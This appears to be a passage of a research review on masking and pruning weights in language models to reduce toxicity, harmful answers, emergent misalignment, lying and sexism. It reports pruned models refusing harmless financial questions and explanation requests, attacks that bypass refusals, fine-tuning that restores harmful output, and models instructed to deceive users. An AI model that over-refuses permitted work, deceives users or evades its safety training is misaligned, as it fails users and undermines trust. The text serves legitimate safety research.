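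The test may understate the damage because Xu and colleagues used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the test data, which also removed any harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged. A model detoxified with similar labels would be most likely to handle those harmless tweets badly.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, studied PPLM, output filtering and the removal of toxic documents from the training data. To test removal, they trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text after removing documents that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.05, only 22 per cent of the documents remained.

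Before filtering, the loss was almost the same on text about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more on text about the women. It also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest initial loss of the ethnic groups tested but the largest increase, so the increases were not simply largest where the model was already weakest.

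Both papers attribute the damage to biased labels, but the evidence is indirect because neither study repeated a method with corrected labels. Removing most of the training data may also hurt performance on rare kinds of text more than on common ones, and African American English made up only about 0.07 per cent of the documents before filtering.

Loss can also miss this kind of damage. Suppose an output filter throws away 95 per cent of all texts about women and lets the rest through. It makes each such text at most 20 times less likely, so for a text of *n* tokens, the average loss rises by no more than

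ln(20) / *n*

For a text of 50 tokens, this is only 0.06 per token, even though the model has almost stopped writing about women. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small gap does not rule it out. A good test would also measure how often the model writes about each group.

No study of a component mask appears to have measured its effect on harmless text that is written in dialect or mentions identity groups. Suau and colleagues came closest with AurA, measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles and on several types of toxic comment. On MPT-7B, AurA raised perplexity from 164.5 to 359.7 on comments that express hatred of an identity group. AurA may have damped neurons that respond to hatred, or neurons that respond to the names of the groups. Measuring perplexity on harmless comments that name the same groups would help to distinguish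 these explanations. The 2021 studies give reason to expect that masks would do some damage to harmless text of these kinds, because masks rely on the same sorts of labels, but the studies do not show how much.

### How a label error enters a mask

Wrong labels can change which edge a search cuts. Suppose that cutting edge A mostly affects harmless text that mentions an identity group, while cutting edge B affects only insults.

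| Rise in loss after the cut | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| On insults | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| On harmless identity mentions | 0.40 | 0 |
| On a harm set with correct labels | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| On a harm set that is 20% harmless identity mentions | 0.12 | 0.096 |

With correct labels, the harm set contains only insults, and B is the better choice. If 20 per cent of the harm set consists of harmless identity mentions, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12 and B scores 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, even though A's effect on insults is less than half of B's. A outscores B once harmless identity mentions exceed about 15 per cent of the harm set.

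The retain set can prevent this mistake if it contains enough harmless identity mentions. In the objective that Li and colleagues use for edges, the benefit of a cut, before any penalty for the number of cuts, is

α × (rise in loss on harm set) − (rise in loss on retain set)

Suppose that α is 0.2 and neither cut affects the rest of the retain set.

| Identity mentions in the retain set | Benefit of cutting A | Benefit of cutting B |
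|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0240 | 0.0192 |
| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0192 |
| 5% | 0.0040 | 0.0192 |

Edge A still ranks above the other edge when identity mentions make up 1 per cent of the retain set, but it ranks below when they make up 5 per cent. The two edges tie at 1.2 per cent. This break-even share is proportional to α, so a search that puts more weight on suppression needs more of these examples. With α = 1, the share would be 6 per cent. Ordinary web text may contain too few harmless mentions of any one group to reach these levels.

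Held-out data would not reveal the problem if its labels contained the same errors. The search would choose A, and A would also raise the loss on held-out text labeled "toxic" more than B would.

Neuron scores can be wrong in a similar way even when every label is correct. Suppose a neuron responds only to identity words, which appear in 20 per cent of toxic comments and 5 per cent of non-toxic ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.20 − 0.05)/2 = 0.575. AurA would multiply its output by 0.85, although the neuron does not distinguish abusive uses of these words from harmless ones.

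### Random error, systematic error and real disagreement

Random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, are the easiest to reduce. If each rater independently makes a mistake 20 per cent of the time, the majority of five raters is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine about 2 per cent. Random errors are also less dangerous for a mask. If the 20 per cent of mislabelled texts in the example were ordinary harmless texts with nothing in common, A would score about 0.04 and B 0.096, so the search would still choose B.

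Adding more raters does not help when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of all raters would mistake a harmless phrase in African American English for abuse. The majority of five raters would mislabel it 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine 73 per cent. Labelling more texts under the same instructions would not help either, because the new labels would contain the same systematic error.

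Matched pairs can reduce a systematic error if they differ in the feature that misleads the raters. Zhou and colleagues used pairs that differed in dialect to correct labels, then retrained their classifier. The share of harmless tweets in African American English that it flagged fell from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent. On a separate set of tweets, the share flagged fell from 12.6 to 10.6 per cent for Black authors and from 7.2 to 6.9 per cent for white authors. These gains are modest. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 to produce such pairs in practice and recommend pairs written by people.

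Adding harmless examples to the retain set is often easier than correcting the harm set, and Jigsaw's work on Perspective suggests it can help. This works only for features researchers know about, and the added examples need reliable labels. If researchers use a biased classifier to select harmless text in a minority dialect, they will leave out the examples it wrongly labels as toxic, which are the ones that matter most.

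When raters genuinely disagree, there may be no correct label to recover. Some raters may find a reclaimed slur acceptable and others may not, even when all of them understand the text. *Web(er) of Hate* draws on a distinction between instructions that set out a rule and instructions that ask for raters' own views. A single label makes sense when raters are asked to apply a detailed rule, because any departure from the rule is an error, but it discards some raters' views when they are asked for their own.

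Keeping each annotator's vote preserves this information. Welbl and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on the share of annotators who called a comment toxic instead of on a majority label. That share shows whether a comment is contested, but not who objects to it. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) models how different groups of annotators judge content about different groups. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists datasets that record annotators' age, race, politics and other traits.

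None of the mask methods described earlier keeps annotators' votes separate. Researchers could learn one mask from each group's labels and compare the masks. Components that appear in every mask would be the safest to switch off. For the others, researchers would have to decide explicitly whose judgement should count, a choice that majority voting leaves implicit.

### Methods that target misleading features

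Masks can also remove a model's reliance on misleading features, at least in classifiers. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) studies versions of BERT that had learned shortcuts. One version, used to predict whether one sentence follows from another, tended to predict that it did when the two shared many words.

To find the weights behind such shortcuts, the researchers first trained a deliberately weak classifier, using very little data or a very small network. They assumed it would learn mainly shortcuts. They then kept BERT's weights frozen and searched for a mask over individual weights, giving less importance to examples that the weak classifier already got right.

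The best mask, learned with a weak classifier as a guide, raised accuracy from 62.0 to 68.7 per cent on a test where shared words are misleading, but lowered it from 84.4 to 81.9 per cent on ordinary examples. Retraining the whole classifier with the same guide gave 67.1 per cent on the misleading test and 81.0 per cent on ordinary examples. A mask learned without the weak classifier reached 64.2 per cent on the misleading test, so about a third of the gain came from masking alone.

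The same mask worsened another shortcut, BERT's tendency to treat words such as "not" as a sign of contradiction. Accuracy on examples where this tendency is misleading fell from 78.5 to 75.6 per cent. A mask based on a different weak classifier, which relied more on such words, raised this accuracy to 79.0 per cent. Masks of this kind therefore remove the shortcuts that their weak classifier learned and may leave others in place.

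Meissner and colleagues did not test toxicity or text generation. Toxicity may be harder than their tasks, where the shortcut is misleading but most labels are right. When labels are wrong, giving some examples less weight in training still leaves errors in the rest. Zhou and colleagues tried to stop their toxicity classifier from relying on dialect by using a related method without masks. The share of harmless tweets in African American English that the classifier flagged fell only from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent, much less than when they corrected the labels.

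Another approach uses data from several sources, assuming that a misleading feature will be less consistent across them than the behaviour itself. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to classifiers that filter a language model's output. Its training objective penalises a classifier that works better on some sources than on others.

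The example with edges A and B shows how this could help a mask. Suppose that half of the harm set comes from a forum where 40 per cent of the labelled texts are harmless identity mentions, and the other half from a forum with no such errors. Cutting A raises the loss by 0.19 on the first forum and 0.05 on the second. Cutting B raises it by 0.072 and 0.12. The averages are unchanged, so A still looks better overall, but its effect varies much more between the forums. A penalty on that variation could lead the search to choose B. The penalty would not help if both forums had the same errors.

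Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers on Civil Comments and tested them on human-labelled text from GPT-3. When they set the strength of the penalty using only the training data, no version of their method was significantly better than ordinary training. When they set it using samples of the text the classifier would later judge, one version lowered the loss from 1.02 to 0.69 on one set of prompts, but there was no significant gain on RealToxicityPrompts. Using this approach for a mask would therefore probably require labelled examples of the model's own output.

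### When one classifier both labels and grades

Human raters can catch errors that a classifier would repeat. Hartmann and colleagues warn that when the same classifier labels the data and grades the result, the grading rewards the classifier's own mistakes. In the invented example, such a classifier could give edge A a better score for the same reason that the search favored it.

Using a second classifier does not fully solve this problem. Detoxify, which was used to grade the edge-cutting and head-masking experiments, was trained on Jigsaw's data from three public competitions, so it may share some of Perspective's errors. According to its documentation, it tends to score swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Welbl and colleagues tried to keep filtering and grading separate by using a BERT classifier for the first and Perspective for the second, but the BERT classifier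 was trained on Civil Comments, so the separation was incomplete.

Errors in toxicity labels matter more as an intervention gets stronger. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. In the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Once most of the real abuse is gone, a further fall in the score may come mainly from the model avoiding harmless words that the classifier scores as toxic.

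Classifiers can also find a difference in toxicity between dialects when human raters do not. With the strictest filter, 22 per cent of prompts in African American English led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14 per cent of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

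Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, so researchers will have to change how they grade masks. Jigsaw will not directly help them move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to rebuild harm sets from those datasets, but not to score what a newly masked model writes.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new work use human labels where possible, and otherwise classifiers with public weights and fixed versions. Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard, take a written definition of harm as part of their input. This makes the definition easier to inspect and change, but the labels then depend on whoever writes it.

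## Zeroing the weights behind harmful answers

Most of the masks so far target offensive language, but a chat model can also do harm in polite prose, for example by helping someone commit fraud. B-TAP, a method from Orgad and colleagues (2026), looks for the individual weights behind such answers and sets them to zero. It zeroes only 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

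### Scoring one weight

The score starts from the loss on a harmful answer, given the request. Let w be a weight and g its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. If w changes by a small amount d, the loss changes by about g·d. Setting the weight to zero means that d = −w, so

change in loss ≈ −w·g

B-TAP scores each weight by w·g, its value times its gradient, or W·∇L for all the weights together. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so zeroing it should raise the loss by 0.1. That would make each token of the harmful answer about 10 per cent less likely on average. The weights with the most negative scores are therefore the best candidates for removal.

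Like other gradient scores, this one covers every component at once but assumes a linear response. This assumption is a smaller problem for one weight than for a whole attention head, because zeroing one weight changes the model very little. But B-TAP zeroes tens of thousands of weights together, and the formula leaves out their interactions.

### Two scores that treat sign differently

Zeroing a weight with a positive score would make the harmful answer more likely. Some of these weights presumably help the model refuse. Keeping the sign of the score prevents them from being zeroed, which partly addresses the objection to AurA that a component may respond to harmful text without helping to produce it.

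Many weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones, since both need grammar and facts. B-TAP therefore computes another score on a retain set and excludes every weight that ranks high on it. This score ignores the sign. Three invented weights show how the rule works:

| Weight | Signed score on harmful answers | Unsigned score on ordinary answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | 0.001 | Zero it |
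| B | −0.12 | 0.090 | Keep it, because ordinary answers depend on it |
| C | +0.11 | 0.002 | Keep it, because it suppresses harmful answers |

The score for harmful answers is signed because researchers want to change those answers in one direction only, while the score for ordinary answers uses absolute values because they want as little change as possible in either direction. If a weight scores +0.08 on one ordinary example and −0.08 on another, the signed average is zero and the weight looks irrelevant, but averaging the absolute values gives 0.08. Orgad and colleagues add that the sign is sensitive to noise, and they found that combining the signed and absolute scores in this way gave the best tradeoff.

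B-TAP adapts both the unsigned score and the exclusion rule from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, who were looking for the weights behind refusals. They wrote the rule as a set difference:

S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_retain(p)

Here S_target(q) contains the top q per cent of weights for the target behaviour, and S_retain(p) contains the top p per cent for ordinary behaviour. In B-TAP's final settings for its three main models, the protected set, S_retain, was 10 to 17.5 times as large as S_target, the set of candidates for removal. Wei and colleagues isolated about 3 per cent of the weights in Llama 2 chat models, thousands of times the share that B-TAP removes.

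*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a score that takes less compute because it needs no gradients. The score is the absolute size of a weight multiplied by the overall size of the inputs that reach it, measured only while the model processes the answer, not the request. It measures how much a weight contributes, but not whether the weight makes the harmful answer more or less likely, so the method depends heavily on comparing safe and unsafe answers. The paper reports large reductions in unsafe output with little loss of ability, on modest hardware.

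### The examples behind the mask

The harm set has 412 requests from AdvBench, with another 100 for validation. AdvBench contains only requests, so Orgad and colleagues disabled each model's refusals and used the answers it then gave. The retain set is 412 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a general collection for training chat models. The researchers found that 412 retain examples worked better than 128 and that adding more made no meaningful difference.

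The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The researchers chose the values of p and q that gave the highest accuracy on TriviaQA while bringing harmfulness below 0.1 on the validation requests. If no values brought harmfulness that low, they minimized it without losing more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. They tested the models on 150 requests in five categories from HEx-PHI, a separate collection. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness.

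The separate test matters because a mask over single weights can, in principle, hold enough information to record many details of the harm set. Choosing 40,000 weights out of 8 billion takes about 760,000 bits, or roughly 95,000 typed characters, compared with 133 bits for the 12-edge mask in GPT-2. Memorisation is less likely with B-TAP because it ranks weights instead of searching for the combination that best fits the examples, but testing on new requests is the only way to tell whether it happened.

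### Harmfulness and damage

Unmodified chat models refuse most harmful requests, so asking them directly would leave little for a mask to improve. The harmfulness scores here therefore come from an attack that gets past many refusals.

| Measure | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, pruned | Qwen 14B, original | Qwen 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
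| Average on other benchmarks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Harmfulness almost disappeared, but accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 4 or 5 points. The loss on Wikipedia text rose by about 0.04 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. This is a good result for such a small mask, though most developers would not accept a 5-point drop in accuracy without a strong reason.

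Some of the improvement comes from extra refusals. On the validation requests, Llama's refusal rate under attack rose from 35 to about 60 per cent after pruning. To see whether the models had also become worse at producing harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals and attacked the models again. With the loss in TriviaQA accuracy limited to 10 points, pruning still reduced harmfulness by 97.0 per cent on Llama, 96.6 per cent on Qwen 14B and 91.8 per cent on Qwen 32B.

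These percentages overstate how well the mask works on new requests, because they come from the setting that worked best for each model on the same validation requests. Under the hardest conditions, the 150 held-out requests with refusals disabled, the mask cut Llama's harmfulness by only about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, and the largest model kept a good deal of its harmfulness.

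Orgad and colleagues also tested five other kinds of attack. Pruned models always scored lower than the originals, by 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on the attack and the model.

#### Are these the right weights?

As a control, the researchers zeroed random weights that matched those in B-TAP's mask in size and in number within each part of the model. In three random draws, harmfulness and general ability stayed at their original levels, so the number of zeroed weights doesn't explain the effect. This is a fairly weak control, though, because zeroing most individual weights in a large model has little effect.

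A harder control kept the highest-scoring weights and zeroed the next group in the ranking. This also reduced harmfulness, but by less than zeroing the top group did, and the gap was wider in the Qwen models and when refusals were disabled. On Llama, zeroing the lower-ranked group damaged instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative even among high-scoring weights.

The few weights behind harmful answers are spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues applied only the part of the mask that fell within a continuous range of layers. In Llama, they needed 16 of the 32 layers to match the effect of the full mask. In the Qwen models, they tried ranges of up to half the layers, and none matched it. By contrast, a few neighbouring layers accounted for most of the effect of the weights behind refusals.

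Masking only the first half of Llama's layers lowered harmfulness to 0.41, while masking only the second half left it at 0.67, the same as without a mask. This seems to conflict with Ganguli and Moraffah's conclusion that late MLPs produce the harmful response. But the two experiments intervene in different ways, and late layers may produce a response that depends on weights much earlier in the model.

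### One mechanism for many harms?

When Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one category of harm, zeroing them also reduced harmful answers in other categories. They compared the sets of weights chosen for different kinds of answers using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. If two sets of 100 weights have 20 in common, the index is 20/180, or 0.11. In all three models, the sets for two categories of harm overlapped more with each other than either did with the set for answering trivia questions.

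This is encouraging for researchers who cannot collect examples of every harm. But the models had learned to refuse requests in all these categories, so the shared weights may support compliance with forbidden requests in general, rather than harmful answers specifically. Such a mask would transfer well between familiar categories but might do little against a harm that training never covered.

The researchers also tested whether their method could isolate any ability they chose. They scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way. Trivia accuracy fell, but harmfulness fell roughly linearly with it. They conclude that the separation between harmful answers and other abilities is a property of the models, not something the method produces for every target.

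The comparison with factual knowledge provides limited evidence because a useful harmful answer needs facts, while a trivia answer doesn't need the ability to assist with crime. Removing factual knowledge should therefore reduce harmfulness even if the two have largely separate mechanisms. A better test would be whether the method can isolate another narrow behaviour, such as writing recipes or giving legal advice. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities may also be separable.

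### How separability grows during training

Harmful answers are easier to remove from models that have had safety training. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. For each version, Orgad and colleagues looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by no more than 10 points.

| Latest training stage | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction | Reduction with refusals disabled |
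|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 47.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 0.65 | 54.7% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 0.67 | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 0.28 | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, seems to help pruning mainly by enabling the model to refuse. After that stage, pruning raised the refusal rate from 46 to 96 per cent, and disabling refusals removed most of the benefit. After DPO, the preference training described earlier, most of the benefit remained even with refusals disabled. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training first adds a mechanism that blocks harmful answers and later concentrates the ability to produce them in a small set of weights.

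A 10-point limit is generous for these models. The pretrained version answered only 38 per cent of the trivia questions correctly, so it could lose more than a quarter of its accuracy and stay within the limit. With a 5-point limit and refusals disabled, the reduction still rose sharply at DPO, from 38.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 83.1 per cent, and was 72.8 per cent after reinforcement learning.

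Other models fit the pattern less well. With a 5-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by 47.5 per cent in the pretrained Llama model and 92.2 per cent in its chat version. But the figures for Qwen 14B were 93.5 and 96.3 per cent, so harmful answers were already separable before chat training. The pretrained Qwen model refused 48 per cent of requests, which led Orgad and colleagues to suspect that its pretraining data included examples of safe behaviour. This is plausible, but only Qwen's developer can check it.

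Model size also matters. Among Qwen chat models, B-TAP could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. It could at 7 billion, but with a substantial loss of ability, and it worked best at 14 and 32 billion. These comparisons do not isolate the cause. The OLMo stages differ in data and total amount of training as well as training method, and Orgad and colleagues call for a controlled experiment.

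### What else the examples pick out

B-TAP's labels are clearer than most toxicity labels, because few people would dispute that an answer helping someone steal personal information is harmful. Irrelevant features of the examples still affected the result.

Chat models normally receive text in a template, with markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. Orgad and colleagues got much better masks when they left this markup out while scoring weights, even though the models work best with it in normal use. They suspect that the markup raised the scores of weights that process formatting. The exclusion rule should protect those weights if the ordinary examples contain the same markup, but the weights could still take up places on the list of candidates, leaving fewer for the weights behind harmful answers. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

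Masks chosen from fewer than 50 examples often harmed general ability. With so few examples, accidental features such as a topic or a repeated phrase have more influence on the average score. This makes the method harder to use for rare kinds of harm, where 50 good examples may be hard to find.

A more worrying effect appeared on harmless financial questions. HEx-PHI contains financial requests that models should refuse, so Orgad and colleagues used a language model to expand a few examples into a set of acceptable questions on similar subjects.

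| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, pruned | Apologies, original | Apologies, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 45.9% |

After pruning, Llama went from answering most of these questions to refusing most of them. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered. The standard benchmarks did not show this behaviour, even though the pruned Llama model would be close to useless to a bank.

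The choice of retain set probably contributed. Wei and colleagues had removed safety-related examples from the Alpaca data by searching for sensitive phrases. Such a filter can also remove harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, which are the examples that would protect legitimate financial advice. The remedy would be to add many acceptable borderline questions to the retain set, as with harmless mentions of minority groups. Orgad and colleagues do not report trying this.

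*TERM* (2026) shows why the choice of harmless examples matters. It examines whether the spread of a model's attention differs between harmful and harmless requests. In many layers, AdvBench requests were harder to distinguish from ordinary instructions than from school mathematics problems. A mask faces a similar risk, although the study measured attention rather than weights. If the retain set consisted of mathematics problems, weights that handle everyday prose would look specific to harm. Ordinary instructions make a better retain set, and harmless questions about fraud or medicine would be better still.

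### Producing harm and recognising it

An ideal mask would stop a model from writing a scam email but leave it able to recognise one. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking the pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. Pruning made the models refuse even these questions, so the researchers had to bypass the refusals to measure what the models could still do.

| Measure | Llama 8B, original | Llama 8B, pruned | Qwen 14B, original | Qwen 14B, pruned |
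|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Requests for explanation refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The explanations were still fairly good, and both models recognised nearly all the harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content and understanding it depend on largely different weights. They also chose a set of weights for each of refusing, explaining and detecting harm, and no two of these sets had a Jaccard index above 0.033.

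The distinction seems real, but "largely preserved" overstates the result. The pruned Llama model called almost a third of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 per cent. In normal use, both pruned models would refuse almost every request to explain why something is harmful, and Qwen would refuse 91 per cent of requests to classify it. A content moderator would have to get past these refusals to use the knowledge that either model retains.

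How well one ability can be separated from others also depends on the ability and the model. In Qwen 14B, Orgad and colleagues removed most of the ability to detect harm and left other abilities mostly intact. In Llama, every attempt strong enough to impair detection also damaged trivia answers and made the model incoherent. Even sets of weights with little overlap can depend on each other, because weights in one set can feed information to weights in another.

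### Relearning from 30 examples

Further training on just 30 harmful examples partly restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers. That is too few to teach the relevant facts from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have survived, though the mask had made it harder to express.

The recovery was incomplete. StrongREJECT sometimes gave high scores to answers that looked harmful but had little useful content, so Orgad and colleagues had another language model rate from 1 to 10 how much each answer would help a malicious user. Answers from unpruned models with the same training had a median rating of 9. Pruned models received many more ratings between 1 and 4. For example, when asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the unpruned model listed a full set of features, while the pruned one gave little more than a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these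 answers 0.95 and 0.81, which greatly understates the difference.

Fine-tuning on thirty examples is a weak test of how long a mask lasts, because anyone who wants to restore the behaviour and can download the model's weights could train it on thousands. Holding the masked weights at zero might not prevent recovery. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had linked to safe behaviour, but this withstood only small amounts of fine-tuning, possibly because training created pathways that bypassed the frozen weights.

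Harmless training can weaken safety too. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, the unpruned Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.300 and the pruned one 0.036. The scores were 0.204 and 0.083 for Qwen 14B, and 0.224 and 0.153 for Qwen 32B. Pruning lowered the score for all three models, but a company that fine-tunes a pruned model for its own work would need to test the model's safety again.

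Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models produce harmful answers, not as a defence ready for deployment. That seems right, since the modified models refuse harmless questions and a little training restores some of the harmful behaviour.

### Masks against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on harmful medical advice may suggest theft to someone who complains about a spouse. Orgad and colleagues studied this effect using bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each topic, they used 1,000 examples to choose weights, zeroed those weights, and then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 other examples.

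Pruning reduced the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects, while zeroing random weights of similar size did not. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on about as strongly as unpruned models did. Weights chosen from one kind of bad advice overlapped more with those chosen from other kinds than with the weights for trivia.

The original B-TAP masks, which target compliance with harmful requests, reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally and by much less than the new masks did. The two problems seem to involve different weights, so a mask against one is not a general safety measure. Some of the new masks also damaged other abilities. For example, the extreme sports mask clearly lowered Qwen 14B's coding scores.

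*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that restricts training instead of zeroing weights. It discourages fine-tuning from strengthening a fixed set of internal features. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent with no loss of quality, but the misalignment returned when training went on long enough, apparently through other features or layers. A weight mask could fail in the same way.

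Stopping training early may be a simpler remedy. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before the wider bad behaviour appeared, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90 per cent of task performance. For a developer who controls the training, this is easier than finding and zeroing weights, so a mask would be worth the trouble only if it worked better.

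## Masks against lying, sexism and sycophancy

B-TAP needs a set of harmful answers to find the weights behind them. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) use pairs of instructions instead. They ask a model the same 25 general-knowledge questions twice, once instructing it to answer falsely and once truthfully, and compare its internal activity while it reads each version. Their method builds a mask without gradients or labelled answers, and takes under two minutes on a model with 8 billion parameters.

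### Scoring weights by contrast

A channel is one position in the input to a weight matrix, and each weight acts on one channel. For every prompt, the program squares the channel's values at all tokens, adds the squares and takes the square root. Let F be the average result for prompts that order a false answer, and T the average for prompts that order a truthful one. The contrast c of the channel, and the score of a weight w on it, are

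c = v·F − (1 − v)·T, where v = r/(1 + r)

score = |w|·c

The contrast is positive only if F is more than 1/r times T. For lying, r is 0.37, so a channel must be about 2.7 times as active under the order to answer falsely. Two invented weights show the effect:

| Weight | F | T | Contrast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = −0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| B = 0.8 | 10 | 5 | −0.95 | −0.76 |

Weight B is larger and its channel's activity rises by more, but that activity only doubles. B therefore gets a negative score, and the method ranks A higher.

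Within each matrix, the mask covers the 4 per cent of weights with the highest scores. The program multiplies these weights by 1 + α and leaves the others alone. If α is −0.5, weight A shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25. At −1 it becomes 0, and at −1.25 it becomes 0.125, with its sign reversed. The researchers chose α for each model using validation data, and on their main test the chosen value always reversed the signs of the masked weights. Allowing only weakening and deletion lowered average honesty on that test only slightly, from 85.3 to 84.6 per cent.

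Although the mask covers 4 per cent of the weights, only 0.1 to 0.8 per cent of the weights have a clearly positive score. The rest of the mask has scores near zero. Rescaling only the weights with positive scores gave 85.0 per cent honesty, the same as the full mask. Rescaling only the rest gave 65.1 per cent, close to the unedited models.

### Honest and sexist answers

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested the mask on five small chat models. LIARS' BENCH has 537 items in which the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) contains an instruction to deceive the user about a factual statement. AI Liar has 1,012 general-knowledge questions with instructions to lie. An answer counts as honest if it matches the unedited model's answer when it isn't told to lie. The researchers excluded factual questions that the model gets wrong even without being told to lie.

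For sexism, they built a separate mask from 25 questions about gender, with instructions to answer in a sexist or a fair way, and tested it on 116 new items. They compared their masks with a steering vector, a system prompt asking for honesty or fairness, and a set-difference mask, which applies an exclusion rule like B-TAP's to the two instructions.

| Method | Honest, LIARS' BENCH | Honest, AI Liar | Sexist answers |
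|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 63.0% | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Paired-instruction mask | 84.9% | 79.4% | 24.3% |
| Steering vector | 78.7% | 74.8% | 50.9% |
| Honesty or fairness prompt | 77.4% | 53.8% | 30.2% |
| Set-difference mask | 76.6% | 72.3% | – |
| Mask with fairness prompt | – | – | 11.9% |

The set-difference mask has no average for sexism because none of its settings passed the researchers' checks on one model. Its weakness on honesty probably comes from its two cutoffs. A large weight that ranks high under both instructions is excluded, even if its channel is three times as active under the instruction to lie. The two rules select almost entirely different weights.

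The paper lists individual honesty results for OLMo-2-7B, but most of its honesty averages fit the smaller OLMo-2-1B. Averaging the listed results gives a rise from 62.6 to 87.2 per cent on LIARS' BENCH and from 56.1 to 82.8 per cent on AI Liar. The main results also give OLMo-2-7B 72.5 per cent on LIARS' BENCH with the mask and 69.1 per cent with the honesty prompt, while an appendix gives 60.3 and 77.5. The gain over the unedited models is large whichever figures are used, but the claim that the mask beats every alternative on all five models is much less secure.

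Results on larger models weaken that claim further. On OLMo-2-32B, the honesty prompt scored 82.8 per cent on LIARS' BENCH and the mask scored 69.8 per cent. On AI Liar, the mask scored higher, at 52.7 per cent to the prompt's 28.6 per cent. A prompt is easy to try, so the mask is easiest to justify when a model's operator can't control the system prompt.

Building the mask requires no labelled answers, but choosing its settings took about 22,000 graded answers per model. The researchers compared five sets of prompts at six strengths each, with the false answer framed as a lie, as fiction or as an honest mistake. When they used the same set of prompts for all models, the mask's lead over the best alternative fell to 1.8 points on LIARS' BENCH and disappeared on AI Liar.

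The mask and the fairness prompt complement each other in reducing sexism. In Llama, the mask alone left 38 sexist answers out of 116 and the prompt alone left 44, but only 19 questions got sexist answers in both cases. With the mask and prompt together, 6 sexist answers remained.

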